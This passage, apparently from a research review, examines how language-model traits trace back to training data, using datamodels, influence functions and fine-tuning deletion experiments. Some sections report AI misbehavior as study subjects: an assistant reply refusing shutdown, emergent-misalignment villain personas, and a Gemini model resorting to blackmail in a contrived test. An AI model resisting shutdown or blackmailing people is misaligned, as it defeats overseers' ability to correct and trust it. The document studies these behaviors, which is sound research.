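For pretraining, the evidence concerns whole sources of data more than single documents. In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) trained language models of 40 million to 760 million parameters on ten different data mixtures and compared their losses on six test sets. Mixtures that helped the small models generally also helped the large ones, even when the small models had used 175 times less compute. The agreement was weaker for the smallest models on two sets of factual questions. Khaddaj and colleagues also used approximate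 datamodels to choose pretraining data for the 760-million-parameter model, which did much better on two language tasks than it did with randomly chosen data. So additive estimates contain useful information about pretraining, but showing how a trait's causes are distributed requires much more accuracy than picking helpful data.

### Additive does not mean diffuse

A datamodel in which one document has a weight of 1 and all the others have a weight of 0 is perfectly additive and as concentrated as possible. Whether effects add is therefore a separate matter from how many documents they come from. One way to express the latter as a single figure is the effective number of documents:

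N_eff = (Σᵢ |wᵢ|)² / Σᵢ wᵢ²

where wᵢ is the weight of document i. If 10,000 documents have equal weight, N_eff is 10,000. Now suppose that ten documents have a weight of 1 each and the other 9,990 have a weight of about 0.001 each, so that the ten carry half of the total. The total is 20 and the sum of squares is about 10, so N_eff is about 40.

In this second corpus, deleting the ten heaviest documents would remove half of the trait, and the other half would be almost impossible to trace. An effective number of 40 suggests a concentrated source and doesn't reflect the diffuse half, so it is best read together with the share of the total that the heaviest documents carry.

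How researchers estimate the weights can also raise or lower N_eff. Saunshi and colleagues show that, given enough retrained models, the L1 penalty shrinks every weight by the same amount and sets any weight smaller than that to zero. If that amount is 0.01, the ten heavy documents keep weights of 0.99, the other 9,990, which make up the diffuse half of the trait, drop to zero, and N_eff falls from 40 to 10. Because the penalty favors sparse answers, a sparse datamodel is weak evidence for the concentrated account.

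Random error has the opposite effect. If none of 50,000 examples had any influence and each estimated weight were noise from a normal distribution centered on zero, N_eff would be 2/π times the number of examples, or about 32,000. A researcher who finds a very high N_eff with weights fitted without a penalty has to show that the weights predict the results of retraining, since pure noise would look just as diffuse.

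### From single prompts to a trait

Recall that a document's influence on a trait is the average of its influences on the separate prompts. The same holds for the weights of a datamodel. Let fⱼ be the score on prompt j and θᵢⱼ the weight of document i for that prompt. If each score is approximately a sum of document effects, then so is the average over m prompts:

T = (1/m) Σⱼ fⱼ ≈ constant + Σᵢ wᵢzᵢ, where wᵢ = (1/m) Σⱼ θᵢⱼ

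The formula for wᵢ is exact for fitted weights if the fit has no L1 penalty, but it can be badly wrong with one. If a document has a weight of 0.005 on every prompt and the penalty sets all weights below 0.01 to zero, the average of its fitted weights is zero, although its true weight for the trait is 0.005. It's safer to fit a datamodel to the average score directly. For methods that differentiate through training, Chen and colleagues point out that one backward pass can give the influences on any weighted combination of prompts, so using the average score for a trait measured on 1,000 prompts takes one pass instead of 1,000.

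We can split each weight into a part shared by all prompts and a part specific to one prompt, θᵢⱼ = sᵢ + eᵢⱼ. If the prompt-specific parts have mean zero and typical size τ, and are independent across prompts, their average over m prompts has a typical size of τ/√m, while the shared part sᵢ doesn't shrink. With 10,000 prompts, the average of the prompt-specific parts is typically a hundred times smaller than the part for a single prompt.

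Independence is a strong assumption. If the peculiar parts have a correlation r between prompts, the typical size of their average is τ√(r + (1 − r)/m), which never falls below τ√r. With a correlation of only 0.01, averaging over any number of prompts shrinks the peculiar parts no more than averaging over 100 independent prompts would. Test prompts that are variations on a template will probably have a higher correlation.

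Ilyas and colleagues found such correlations among images. When they looked for the main patterns in the weights of different targets, the targets at either end of a pattern shared features like pose or color. Retraining without the training images most important to a pattern lowered accuracy on the targets that depended on them. But the top 500 patterns accounted for only half of the variation, so much of each image's dependence on the training data was specific to that image or to a small group.

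Some prompts may also count far more than others in the average. Chen and colleagues measured the overall size of the training data's influence on each of 600 next-token predictions, and the largest influence was more than ten million times the smallest. The top quarter of predictions accounted for 77 percent of the total squared size. An average of such scores mostly reflects the prompts on which the model is easy to influence. Scoring every prompt between 0 and 1 limits the problem, because one prompt can move an average over m prompts by at most 1/m.

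Averaging over prompts can make a trait look less diffuse. Suppose one customer-service manual among 10,000 documents raises agreement by 0.1 on every prompt, and every document also has an effect that varies independently from prompt to prompt, with a typical size of 0.01. On a single prompt, these small effects together outweigh the manual's, and N_eff is about 6,300. Averaged over 10,000 prompts, they shrink to about 0.0001 each while the manual's effect stays at 0.1, and N_eff falls to about 80. If the shared effect had been spread evenly over all the documents, N_eff would have stayed high. The average over many prompts is therefore the right quantity for comparing the diffuse and concentrated accounts.

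### When any one document is enough

An additive datamodel assumes that each document has a fixed effect, which is false when documents are redundant. Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 equivalent documents, any one of which is enough to produce the full trait. The probability that a random half of the corpus contains none of them is 1/2¹⁰⁰⁰, so effectively every model retrained on a random half shows the trait. Because the output doesn't vary, the fit gives each of the 1,000 documents a weight of practically zero, even though deleting all of them would eliminate the trait.

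With fewer copies, one can calculate the weights exactly. In a fit without a penalty, a document's weight is the average difference its presence makes. Here, each of n equivalent documents makes a difference only when the other n − 1 are absent, so its weight is 1/2ⁿ⁻¹.

| Equivalent documents | Fitted weight of each | Predicted loss of the trait if all are removed | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
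| 1 | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 1/4 | 75% | 100% |
| 5 | 1/16 | 31% | 100% |
| 10 | 1/512 | 2% | 100% |
| 1,000 | practically 0 | 0% | 100% |

This procedure would therefore barely detect the ten copies of a manual in the earlier example, even though it removes half of the corpus at a time rather than one document. The problem wouldn't show in the effective number, which would be 10 because the copies have equal weights and the formula ignores how small those weights are. With real data, random error would probably obscure such small weights.

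Measuring log-odds instead of a rate helps only if each further document makes the model more confident. The log-odds then keep rising after the rate has leveled off, and the documents get visible weights. If further documents add nothing, the log-odds are flat too.

Smaller subsets would also help, because they more often leave out a whole group. Ilyas and colleagues saw this with near-duplicate images, some of which got large weights when models were trained on a tenth of the data but not on half. They warn that the weights of common kinds of image can be tiny even when the images' total effect is large. But to detect the effect of 1,000 equivalent documents, a researcher would need subsets with roughly a thousandth of the corpus. A language model trained on so little text might lack the trait simply because it is a bad language model.

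Another approach drops the assumption that effects add. For two interchangeable documents, the correct formula is z₁ + z₂ − z₁z₂, where the last term cancels the double counting. For two documents that have an effect only together, like the earlier pair about AI assistants and hotel concierges, the formula is z₁z₂. A linear fit on random halves gives each document in that pair a weight of 1/2, so it predicts that removing one would halve the trait, when the trait would actually disappear.

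*Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (Heidari, Arefin and colleagues, 2026) introduced datamodels that can represent such combinations compactly, even when they involve many groups of data. The paper tested them on small networks that had to chain three additions, with training data divided into 24 groups. Several groups covered the same step and could replace one another, but the networks needed a combination of groups that covered different steps. After 1,024 training runs, the linear datamodel had a normalized error of 0.669, compared with 0.071 for the best of the new datamodels. Doubling the number of runs from 512 had barely improved the linear datamodel, so its error came from its linear form rather than from too few runs.

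They had built that task to contain strong interactions. In a more ordinary test, they fine-tuned Qwen2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model, on different selections of facts about sports and music. The linear datamodel explained 58 percent of the variation in the results and a single one of their datamodels explained 67 percent, a modest gain given how much both figures varied between repeats. A sum of separate effects therefore captures much, but not all, of what happens in this kind of fine-tuning.

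Heidari and colleagues treat each group of examples as a unit, which suggests a simpler remedy for redundancy. If a researcher puts all 1,000 equivalent documents into one group and includes or removes them together, the group gets its full weight of 1, even in a linear datamodel. But the researcher has to know in advance which documents are equivalent. A keyword search might be enough for the paperclip story, but it is much harder to choose search terms that would find every text that could teach a model to agree with people.

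## What influence measurements on language models show about concentration

Fitting a datamodel requires training many models, but an influence function needs only one trained model to estimate the effect of adding one more copy of a passage to the training data.

A toy model with a single parameter is enough to show the calculation. Suppose the parameter is a guess at a typical number, and training picks the guess that minimizes the average of half the squared distance to 1,000 training numbers. The best guess is their mean, say 50. To estimate what adding the number 150 would do:

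1. Measure how hard the new example pulls on the parameter. This is the slope of the loss on that example, which here has a size of 150 − 50 = 100.
2. Measure how strongly the existing data resists. This is the curvature of the average loss, which here is 1. If it were 4, the parameter would move a quarter as far.
3. Divide the pull by the curvature and by the number of examples. The result is 0.1, so the estimated new guess is 50.1. The exact answer is 50.0999.
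4. Multiply by how much the output of interest changes when the parameter changes.

With billions of parameters, each slope becomes a long list of numbers and the curvature becomes a table H with a row and a column for every parameter. The influence of a passage z is then

influence(z) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

where θ stands for the trained parameters, ∇L is the slope of the loss on the passage, and ∇f is the slope of the output of interest, such as the log-probability of a particular reply. Dividing by the number of training passages gives the effect of one added copy.

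For a model with 52 billion parameters, H would have about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries. Roger Grosse and colleagues made the calculation feasible at that size in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*. They treated the layers as independent, built each layer's curvature from two much smaller tables, and left out the attention layers.

Unlike the toy model, real networks do not sit exactly at the minimum of their loss, because developers stop training earlier and because many settings of the parameters fit the data about equally well. Grosse and colleagues therefore interpret the estimate more narrowly, as the change that would result if the finished model took in the extra passage while staying close to its current parameters and outputs. They checked their estimates against this change, not against retraining, and they expect the method to miss large reorganizations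 during training. This seriously limits what the method can show about traits, because the trait directions that Moskvoretskii and colleagues found form very early in pretraining, long before the point at which Grosse and colleagues computed influence.

### Uneven, but spread over many passages

Grosse and colleagues scanned more than 5 million training passages for their influence on individual replies. Among the 500 most influential passages, the scores roughly follow a power law, meaning that the number of passages with influence near x is proportional to x^−α. For a reply in which an AI assistant refuses to be shut down, α is 2.28, so passages with twice the influence are about one-fifth as common. This tail is heavy because α is below 3, which means the largest few scores dominate the sum of squares however many passages one scans. If that fit held for the rest of the corpus, a hundred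 times more text would eventually raise the effective number of documents only seven- or eightfold.

They also added up all the positive influence on each reply in a 22-billion-parameter model. The top 1 percent of passages accounted for between 12 and 52 percent of it, depending on the reply. They suspect these figures understate the concentration, because leaving out negative scores keeps random errors from cancelling out, which inflates the total.

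No single passage had much influence on a reply. A passage with an influence score of 1 would multiply the probability of the whole reply by e, or about 2.7. Scores above 0.1 were rare, and none of the eight plotted replies had a passage that scored above 1. Making a reply e⁵⁰ times more probable would take the combined effect of 500 passages with a score of 0.1 each.

These findings are compatible because even 1 percent of a corpus is many passages. It is 50,000 in a scan of 5 million and would be 10 million in a corpus of a billion. The heavy tail counts against the simplest version of the diffuse account, in which all contributions are of similar size. It supports the concentrated account only if someone can pick out those 10 million passages. With a perfect ranking, deleting the top 1 percent would remove 12 to 52 times as much positive influence as deleting 1 percent at random, which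 doesn't fit the description "not far above random".

Larger models may draw on their data more diffusely, but the two examples here don't establish a trend. For a reply about trading off helpfulness against harmlessness, Grosse and colleagues show a passage with an influence of 0.681 for an 810-million-parameter model and one with an influence of 0.126 for a 52-billion-parameter model. For a sentence about measuring inflation, the scores were 0.122 and 0.055.

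### One reply is not a trait

All these figures describe single replies. Averaging over prompts could make the distribution of influence either more or less even, and Grosse and colleagues didn't measure which. They also computed influence only on pretrained models, even though a fine-tuned assistant had written the replies, so the results can't show what post-training contributed.

The passages give some idea of which sources many replies might share. For the reply refusing shutdown, the smaller model's top 20 passages shared only short strings of words with it. One of them, for example, was about a government with no right to "continue existing". The larger model's most influential passage was a scene in which the computer Hal seems lonely and asks the crew to stay, and the next was about a man dying of thirst in a desert. Shanahan and colleagues likewise pointed to both fictional machines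 and human characters.

A single reply also contains much that is unrelated to the trait. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) describes a model fine-tuned on extreme opinions and then asked about revenge. The model recommended a black-market weapon and mentioned identity checks and privacy in passing. Standard influence functions traced this reply to training examples about legal terms, tax relief and culinary experiences.

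They address this by changing the output of interest, f in the formula, to the strength of the model's activity along a trait direction, such as one for "evil" or sycophancy. With this change, the main sources for the revenge reply were examples about historical oppression, conspiracy theories and crime. They also add up influence over groups of examples that share a topic or theme. This makes the results easier to interpret but doesn't solve the redundancy problem, because the ten identical manuals each score zero, so their total is still zero.

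Kowal and colleagues found that a small subset of the training data can have most of the influence on a trait. According to their summary, a model fine-tuned on the examples that ranked highest for evil in a set of insecure code had an evil score of about 10 percent, compared with about 1 percent for a model fine-tuned on the full set. But half of the examples in these fine-tuning sets were harmful by design, and influence might be distributed very differently in a corpus that wasn't assembled that way.

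### Do high scores find the right documents?

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested influence methods by training one model on a full corpus and another on the same corpus without any sentences that had a certain property, such as containing a reflexive like "himself". If only the first model learned the property, a good influence method should rank the removed sentences highly. They tried three methods on small models trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens. On average the high-scoring sentences were relevant, but they didn't always have the property, and the results varied with the property, model size and method.

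This was a favorable test, because Sindlinger and colleagues deliberately chose properties that plausibly depend on specific examples. They acknowledge that a model may also pick up a property by combining other things it has learned, in which case no set of sentences fully accounts for it. They cite Misra and Mahowald, who removed phrases like "a beautiful five days" from a corpus and found that models still learned the construction from related phrases. They also cite an experiment with invented words that found no learning from such indirect evidence. If traits are diffuse in the sense of claim (c), a test like theirs has no correct answer to compare the scores with.

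In one study, researchers rescaled the influence scores so that passages with unusually large gradients wouldn't dominate. This is sensible for finding relevant text, but it can make influence look less concentrated because it removes some of the differences in size that produce a heavy tail. Comparing the share held by the top 1 percent across studies therefore requires checking for such rescaling.

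Which examples appear to matter also depends on the method. In most of the datasets Kowal and colleagues used, scores from their own method correlated with those from standard influence functions at only 0.37 to 0.45. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone could exploit such differences by choosing whichever method supports the claim they want to make.

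Retraining a model without the top-ranked examples is the obvious way to check influence estimates. Kowal and colleagues and the interpretability company Goodfire, in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, both did this, but only for fine-tuning data. Grosse and colleagues did not retrain their models, so their figures are estimates of influence, not measured effects of removing examples.

### Villains on the web

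The closest thing to a measurement for traits in pretraining data comes from Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. They wanted to know where the malicious personas behind emergent misalignment come from. They fine-tuned four open models on subtly harmful advice and compared the models' internal features with those of models fine-tuned on good advice. They then strengthened individual features in the well-behaved models. When they strengthened one feature in Google's Gemma 3 27B, up to 62 percent of its answers were misaligned, compared with at most 35 percent after fine-tuning on the harmful advice. Strengthening randomly chosen features had almost no such effect.

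They then ranked a million web documents by how strongly each one activated 23 of the harmful features. Stories about villains and domination recurred among the top documents, along with first-person accounts of abuse, opinion blogs and fan pages about fictional characters. For other features, the top documents had no obvious genre. Sarcasm features responded to documents on very different topics that shared only a mocking tone, and in some cases no topic made up more than 10 percent of the top documents. The sample contained equal numbers of documents on 24 topics, so an even spread would have given each topic about 4 percent.

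The personas behind a single kind of misbehavior seem to have both concentrated and diffuse sources. The villain personas probably come from a genre that a filter could partly remove, while sarcasm appears throughout the training data.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. A feature that a model learned from a million mildly sarcastic posts would still respond most strongly to the most sarcastic page on the web, so the top-ranked documents show what the feature detects, but not necessarily what the model learned it from. The developers of the four models haven't published their pretraining data, so Vetter and colleagues substituted a public collection and can't tell whether the models were trained on the documents they ranked. They acknowledge that the ranking doesn't establish cause.

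They tested whether fine-tuning on such documents could cause misalignment. For three of the features, they selected 1,000 highly ranked documents, cleaned up the text, and paired each with a prompt it could plausibly answer. The highest rate of misaligned answers was 4.6 percent, in a model that also gave incoherent answers 32 percent of the time. They then had a language model write new question-and-answer pairs based on the same documents. Training on these produced misaligned answers up to about 10 percent of the time, while fewer than 10 percent were incoherent.

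Pairs based on random documents also caused some misalignment, so part of this effect came from the format or the machine-written style. For Gemma 3, the misalignment rate was 4.0 percent with random documents and 10.4 percent with the selected ones. For the smaller Gemma 2, the rates were 3.8 and 6.3 percent. The choice of documents therefore accounted for more than half of the effect in Gemma 3 and less than half in Gemma 2.

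The human-written stories may still have helped form the personas, because fine-tuning a finished assistant on 1,000 stories is very different from pretraining on millions of them. Vetter and colleagues suggest that the synthetic pairs attach an existing persona to the role of the assistant. In the terms used earlier, a model could learn from a villain story how villains behave (a change in t) without the Assistant becoming more likely to be one (a change in w).

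### Influence on when, not whether

Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, retrained their models, but they studied induction heads, which are a mechanism rather than a trait. An induction head is a component that helps a model continue repeated patterns. If "Mrs" was followed by "Dalloway" earlier in a text, the head raises the probability of "Dalloway" after the next "Mrs". These heads emerge fairly suddenly early in training. Chen, Luo and Pan estimated each training sample's influence on the heads in small models of 14 million to 160 million parameters.

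The top 10 percent of samples accounted for up to half of the influence. Many were highly repetitive, such as computer markup, database entries or the meaningless string "Aczg" repeated. When the researchers deleted high-influence samples (at most 10 percent of the data), the heads emerged later or more weakly. Duplicating those samples made the heads emerge sooner. Deleting or duplicating the same number of random samples had almost no effect.

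The researchers conclude that the influential samples mostly affect how quickly the heads form, and that the heads' eventual formation is a "collective property" of the data. The models with deleted samples eventually reached about the same scores as the models with duplicated ones, and the heads continued to develop when the researchers ignored a random 95 percent of the samples during the critical period. The source of the heads therefore seems less concentrated than the earlier results alone would suggest.

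This is a clear case of uneven influence together with redundancy. If traits behave similarly, a ranking could correctly identify the documents that a trait depends on at one point in training, even though deleting them would only delay the trait. But the random 5 percent still contained much repetitive text, so the experiment doesn't show that induction heads would form without such text. It also doesn't show that sycophancy develops like an induction head, which is useful for predicting almost any text.

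### Images that no single source explains

Dai and Gifford (2026), in *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, removed the influence of training images directly instead of estimating it. They studied diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise step by step, and built each one as a group of separately trained models whose outputs are averaged. Each training image went to a different combination of these models. Switching off every model trained on a given image removes that image's influence completely, but leaves at least one model trained on each of the other images.

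They built 24 such groups, trained on between 256 and 162,770 images. For each generated picture, they left out one training image at a time and recorded the largest change any omission caused. In some groups they instead left out all the images of one person or all the works of one artist. The largest change shrank as the training set grew, and the shrinking share of data in each omission does not fully explain this. When they divided the training images into 96 random parts and left out one part at a time, which kept that share constant, the effect was still smaller with 8,192 images than with 256. They also retrained 1,280 ordinary models, each without one image, and saw the same decline.

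Dai and Gifford's explanation is that the features that matter are spread redundantly through the training set, which is claim (b) of the diffuse account. Because this redundancy is a property of the data rather than the type of model, they think the same is likely to happen in other types of model. *When AI art has no author* (2026), MIT's own report on the work, calls it an open question whether this happens in large language models.

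The parallel with traits is limited in other ways too. A generated picture corresponds to a single reply, not to a tendency across thousands of replies. "Unattributable" usually means that leaving out any single training image changed the picture only slightly. In a test with pure black-and-white images, only 14 of 3,731 generated pictures stayed exactly the same whichever training image the researchers left out. Dai and Gifford also say that their results don't rule out tracing a picture to a larger group of images.

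## Removing the responsible examples from fine-tuning data

A small fine-tuning run, unlike pretraining, takes little enough compute to repeat dozens of times, so researchers can delete the examples that seem responsible for a trait and retrain. Rosser and Lee (2026) did this in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*.

Rosser and Lee used OLMo 3 7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). *Olmo 3* (2025) names the data used in each stage of the model's training. They started with the version that had finished midtraining but not begun supervised fine-tuning. To save computation, they fine-tuned it on about 25,000 examples, a 1 percent sample of the usual data. They also trained only an adapter, a small set of added weights, and left the original weights fixed.

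They chose seven behaviors on which the fine-tuned model differed from its starting point: using bold type, presenting both sides of an issue, citing ethical frameworks such as utilitarianism, leaning liberal, siding with the Chinese government, telling upset users that their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests while suggesting something else. For each behavior they wrote 100 test questions and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 score the answers.

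They then ranked all 25,000 examples by how much each seemed to contribute to a behavior, using four kinds of method:

- An influence function of the type that Grosse and colleagues developed.
- A probe, which is a simple classifier. It learned to tell the model's internal activity on answers that strongly show the behavior from its activity on answers that show the opposite.
- A comparison of activity. This looks at how fine-tuning shifts the model's internal activity on questions that bring out the behavior, and picks the training examples with a similar shift.
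- An LLM judge. Gemini 3 Flash read each example and rated it from −5 to 5.

For each ranking, Rosser and Lee retrained the model after deleting the top 10 percent of the examples, and in a second round after deleting the top 25 percent. They also deleted the same number of examples at random. This comparison is essential because a model that makes the same number of passes through less data takes fewer training steps, as *LoRIF* (2026) points out, and a trait can weaken just because the model trained less.

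Targeted deletion was generally no better than random deletion. Targeted deletion of 10 percent of the examples made little difference to any behavior except refusal. The most surprising case is the remark that feelings are valid. Only about 50 of the 25,000 examples (0.2 percent) contain "valid" together with a word like "feelings" or "concern". After Rosser and Lee deleted 2,500 examples, the model made the remark as often as before. Unless the rankings missed most of those 50 examples, the habit doesn't depend on them.

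In one run, trained without the examples that the probe ranked highest for ethical frameworks, the model cited such frameworks much less. The deletion may not be the cause, because this run did a poor job of turning the model into an assistant, and the model scored like the midtrained model on all the other behaviors too.

They also deleted more and more of the examples that the judge ranked highest for presenting both sides. The behavior declined at the same rate as when they deleted examples at random. This looks more like many examples each contributing a little than like redundancy, which predicts almost no change until very little data is left. Deleting examples also shortened training, which could explain the decline too.

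### A test with a known culprit

These results would be weak evidence if the methods couldn't find responsible examples in any data set, so Rosser and Lee built one in which they knew which examples were responsible. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which cause emergent misalignment, with 6,000 harmless conversations. For each method, they deleted the 6,000 examples it selected, retrained the model, and collected 100 answers to each of eight questions.

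| How they chose the 6,000 examples to delete | Harmful examples left | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| No deletion | 6,000 | 18.72% |
| Random | 2,981 | 13.94% |
| Influence function | 1,751 | 12.15% |
| Comparison of activity | 1,942 | 6.14% |
| Probe | 1,417 | 2.65% |
| LLM judge | 163 | 0% |
| Known source of each example | 0 | 0% |

The judge and the probe clearly work here. The influence function beat random deletion by only 1.8 points, which is about the size of the sampling error with 800 answers per model. It also left fewer harmful examples in the data than the comparison of activity did, yet the resulting model was misaligned twice as often. Its failure on the seven behaviors is therefore weak evidence about where those behaviors come from, and the failures of the judge and the probe are stronger evidence.

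Even so, this was an easy test. Half of the data was harmful, all of it was on one subject, and a language model can easily recognize reckless financial advice. It is much harder to see what in an answer about sorting algorithms might make a model more liberal. The judge's instructions may also have made this harder. Only the description of the behavior changed each time, and the instructions always told the judge to look for signs such as deference and hedging, which makes sense for presenting both sides but not for using bold type.

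### Training on code alone

In another experiment, which didn't depend on any ranking, Rosser and Lee trained the midtrained model only on the coding problems in the data, and separately only on the reasoning and science problems. This removed nearly every conversation about feelings or politics. Most of the behaviors still appeared, but bold type and validating feelings were less prominent than after training on the full mixture, and refusal did not increase.

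If fine-tuning on a narrow set of coding problems is enough to make a model present both sides of a political question, then no set of examples about politics is necessary for that behavior. This is claim (b), redundancy, applied to the fine-tuning data.

The researchers also tried editing the data instead of deleting examples. Bold type is the easiest of the behaviors to identify because pairs of asterisks mark it. They removed the asterisks and retrained, but the share of answers with bold type did not fall.

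Part of the explanation is that the midtrained model could already do most of these things. It often failed to behave like an assistant, and only 14.5 percent of its responses scored above zero as usable assistant answers, compared with 49 percent after fine-tuning. But when Rosser and Lee started its reasoning with "Okay," or counted only the usable answers, its behavior moved closer to the fine-tuned model's, and for some behaviors the gap closed completely. A sizeable gap remained for bold type, validating feelings and refusal, which were also the three behaviors that were weaker after training on code.

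In a related test, Rosser and Lee took answers from Ai2's own fine-tuned model, cut them off just before a behavior appeared, and had both that model and the midtrained model continue them. For most behaviors, the midtrained model continued much as the fine-tuned model did. They concluded that fine-tuning had mostly made the model take the role of an assistant more reliably, and that the only behaviors it had taught were validating feelings and refusing.

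### Why refusal is different

Deleting the examples that the judge or the probe ranked highest reduced refusal more than deleting random ones. Rosser and Lee also took the 25 percent of examples ranked highest for refusal and added them to the coding problems. The model began to refuse, and it refused more than a model trained on the full mixture without the top 10 percent.

A likely reason is that a cautious assistant and a reckless one would write the same sorting function, so coding problems don't favor either persona. The model needs examples of refusal, which are easy to recognize.

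But this can't be the whole explanation, because fine-tuning also seems to have taught the model to validate feelings, and deleting the top-ranked examples didn't remove that behavior.

Goodfire had more success with a related behavior. Preference training had taught OLMo 2 7B to comply with harmful requests that came with a formatting instruction, such as a word limit. The researchers deleted the 30,000 preference pairs that their probe ranked highest, about 8 percent of the data, and the rate of harmful replies fell by 63 percent. Twenty language models had written the replies in the full preference dataset, and removing the data from the worst four models lowered the rate by 84 percent. In the pairs that ranked highest, the preferred reply complied with a harmful or explicit request and the rejected one refused.

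A narrow quirk can come from even fewer examples. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, studied Tülu 3, an earlier Ai2 model that sometimes denied true facts. Asked when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, it answered that he hadn't. They traced this to about 250 of the 940,000 training examples. In these, an assistant corrects questions with false premises, such as when James Watt invented the airplane. Removing those examples, or adding examples that confirm true facts, made the model deny true facts less often.

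The concentrated account is most successful here, but the quirk depends on one form of question, so it isn't a disposition in the sense used here. The 250 examples belong to a set of about 11,000 that teach the model to push back against users. In the same experiment, leaving out the whole set lowered the model's general tendency to contradict people, which is closer to a disposition. The set is still only about 1 percent of the data, and it is easy to identify because someone assembled it for this purpose.

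### Changing the teacher

Much fine-tuning data now consists of replies written by another language model, called the teacher. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (June 2026), Google DeepMind's interpretability team kept the prompts the same and changed which teacher wrote the replies.

The team studied this stage because of an earlier result. *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* compared Gemini models that had only pretraining and supervised fine-tuning with the production versions, and found the two remarkably similar on safety tests. One commenter suggested that Google's reinforcement learning for safety might be weak, and the team warned against applying the result to other companies' models.

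The researchers studied three traits of Gemini 3 Flash. It expressed negative emotion when repeatedly told it was wrong, doubted that the year was really 2026, and resorted to blackmail in a highly contrived test scenario. They measured its doubt about the year with 800 requests to summarize documents from 2026. They drew 10,000 random prompts from the OLMo 3 fine-tuning data and trained the pretrained version of Gemini 3 Flash on four sets of replies. One set was OLMo's original data, which came from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1 wrote the others.

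Date confusion and blackmail persisted when Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the replies, but not with the original OLMo replies. With the other teachers, the student's scores also moved toward the teacher's, though the match was loose. Students were less confused about the date and blackmailed more often than their teachers. Since the prompts and the pretrained model were the same each time, the replies must have caused the difference.

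Negative emotion followed a different pattern. It fell when the researchers changed the prompts and depended little on the teacher. They took this as evidence against a single "Gemini-ness" behind all three traits.

They then combined two teachers, randomly assigning Gemini's replies to some prompts and OLMo's to the rest. Date confusion rose smoothly with Gemini's share of the replies. Blackmail appeared with fewer Gemini replies and varied more between runs.

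The most informative runs divided the prompts by subject. In 734 of the 10,000, one of the two replies mentioned a date. The trained model was confused about the date when Gemini's replies were used for those prompts and OLMo's for the rest, but not when the teachers were switched. The same was true of blackmail and the 540 prompts that involved role-play. So replacing Gemini's replies with OLMo's on 5 to 10 percent of the prompts could remove a trait, but dropping those prompts and keeping Gemini's replies to the rest had almost no effect.

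### Dropping and swapping

An invented example shows how both results can be true. Suppose that before fine-tuning, a model gives equal weight to a persona that doubts it is 2026 and one that accepts it. Gemini's replies to the date prompts favor the doubting persona by 400 to 1. Its thousands of other replies contain faint hints that together favor the doubting persona by 20 to 1. Another teacher's replies favor the accepting persona by the same ratios.

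| Replies to date prompts | Replies to other prompts | Odds of the doubter | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Gemini | 8,000 to 1 | over 99.9% |
| Dropped | Gemini | 20 to 1 | 95% |
| Other teacher | Gemini | 1 to 20 | 5% |
| Gemini | Other teacher | 20 to 1 | 95% |

The date prompts are by far the strongest evidence in this data, but dropping them hardly matters because the other replies provide enough evidence for the doubter. Swapping removes the evidence for the doubter and adds strong evidence against it.

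Dropping examples therefore tests whether a trait depends on them, while swapping tests whether new replies to the same prompts can override the rest of the data. A successful swap doesn't show that the old replies were responsible, because swapping Gemini's date replies would have brought the odds down to 1 to 20 even if those replies had been neutral. The run in the last row, where Gemini's date replies are the only Gemini replies in the data, shows that they can cause the confusion.

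Swapping examples instead of dropping them also has the practical advantage of keeping the number of examples and the range of subjects the same. Dropping every prompt about dates leaves the model with no fine-tuning on dates, so it may fall back on what it learned in pretraining.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a similar contrast in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, which studied how readily four small models decline to answer questions that have no known answer. They used influence functions to select 2.5 percent of the fine-tuning examples, then either deleted them, doubled their weight, or kept the instructions and rewrote the replies. Deleting and doubling had weak effects that sometimes went in the wrong direction. Rewriting had strong effects in both directions, and it worked better on the selected examples than on random ones.

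Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment with safety refusals in OLMo 2 7B, and their results complicate the idea that refusal is easy to filter. The original model scored 0.841 on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. Deleting the examples that seemed to contribute most to refusal lowered the score to 0.825, while deleting random ones lowered it to 0.806. Rewriting the selected examples so that the assistant complied lowered it to 0.416, compared with 0.631 for random examples. They deleted a much smaller share than Rosser and Lee did, and used the type of method that did worst in Rosser and Lee's control test. Either difference could explain why deletion failed.

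### Four explanations

Weak attribution methods probably explain some of the failed deletions. But they can't explain why training on code alone brought back most of the behaviors, since that experiment used no ranking.

A filter could also miss mild examples. A reply with a line like "that bug must be frustrating" might teach a model a little of the habit of validating feelings, even though no judge would give it a high score. Google DeepMind's team considers this a real possibility for date confusion. The explanation fits bold type poorly, because an asterisk is either there or not, but the bold type result is in dispute.

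Rosser and Lee propose the remaining two explanations. The signal may be spread thinly over all the examples, so that even coding answers teach a bit of each behavior. Or the model may already have an assistant persona that presents both sides and leans liberal, and training on almost any assistant data makes it adopt that persona. They lean toward the second explanation, partly because OLMo 3's midtraining data already includes assistant-style text.

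To test midtraining's role, Rosser and Lee repeated some experiments starting from the version of OLMo 3 that had only been through pretraining. This model scored above zero as an assistant just 0.6 percent of the time, and starting its reasoning with "Okay," didn't help. After four times as much fine-tuning, it showed mostly the same behaviors as in the earlier experiments. Targeted deletion now worked somewhat better, especially for validating feelings, and training on a narrow subject reproduced the behaviors less fully. Both changes would be expected if midtraining had supplied part of the persona. But deletion still worked less well than they expected, so midtraining can't be the only reason it fails.

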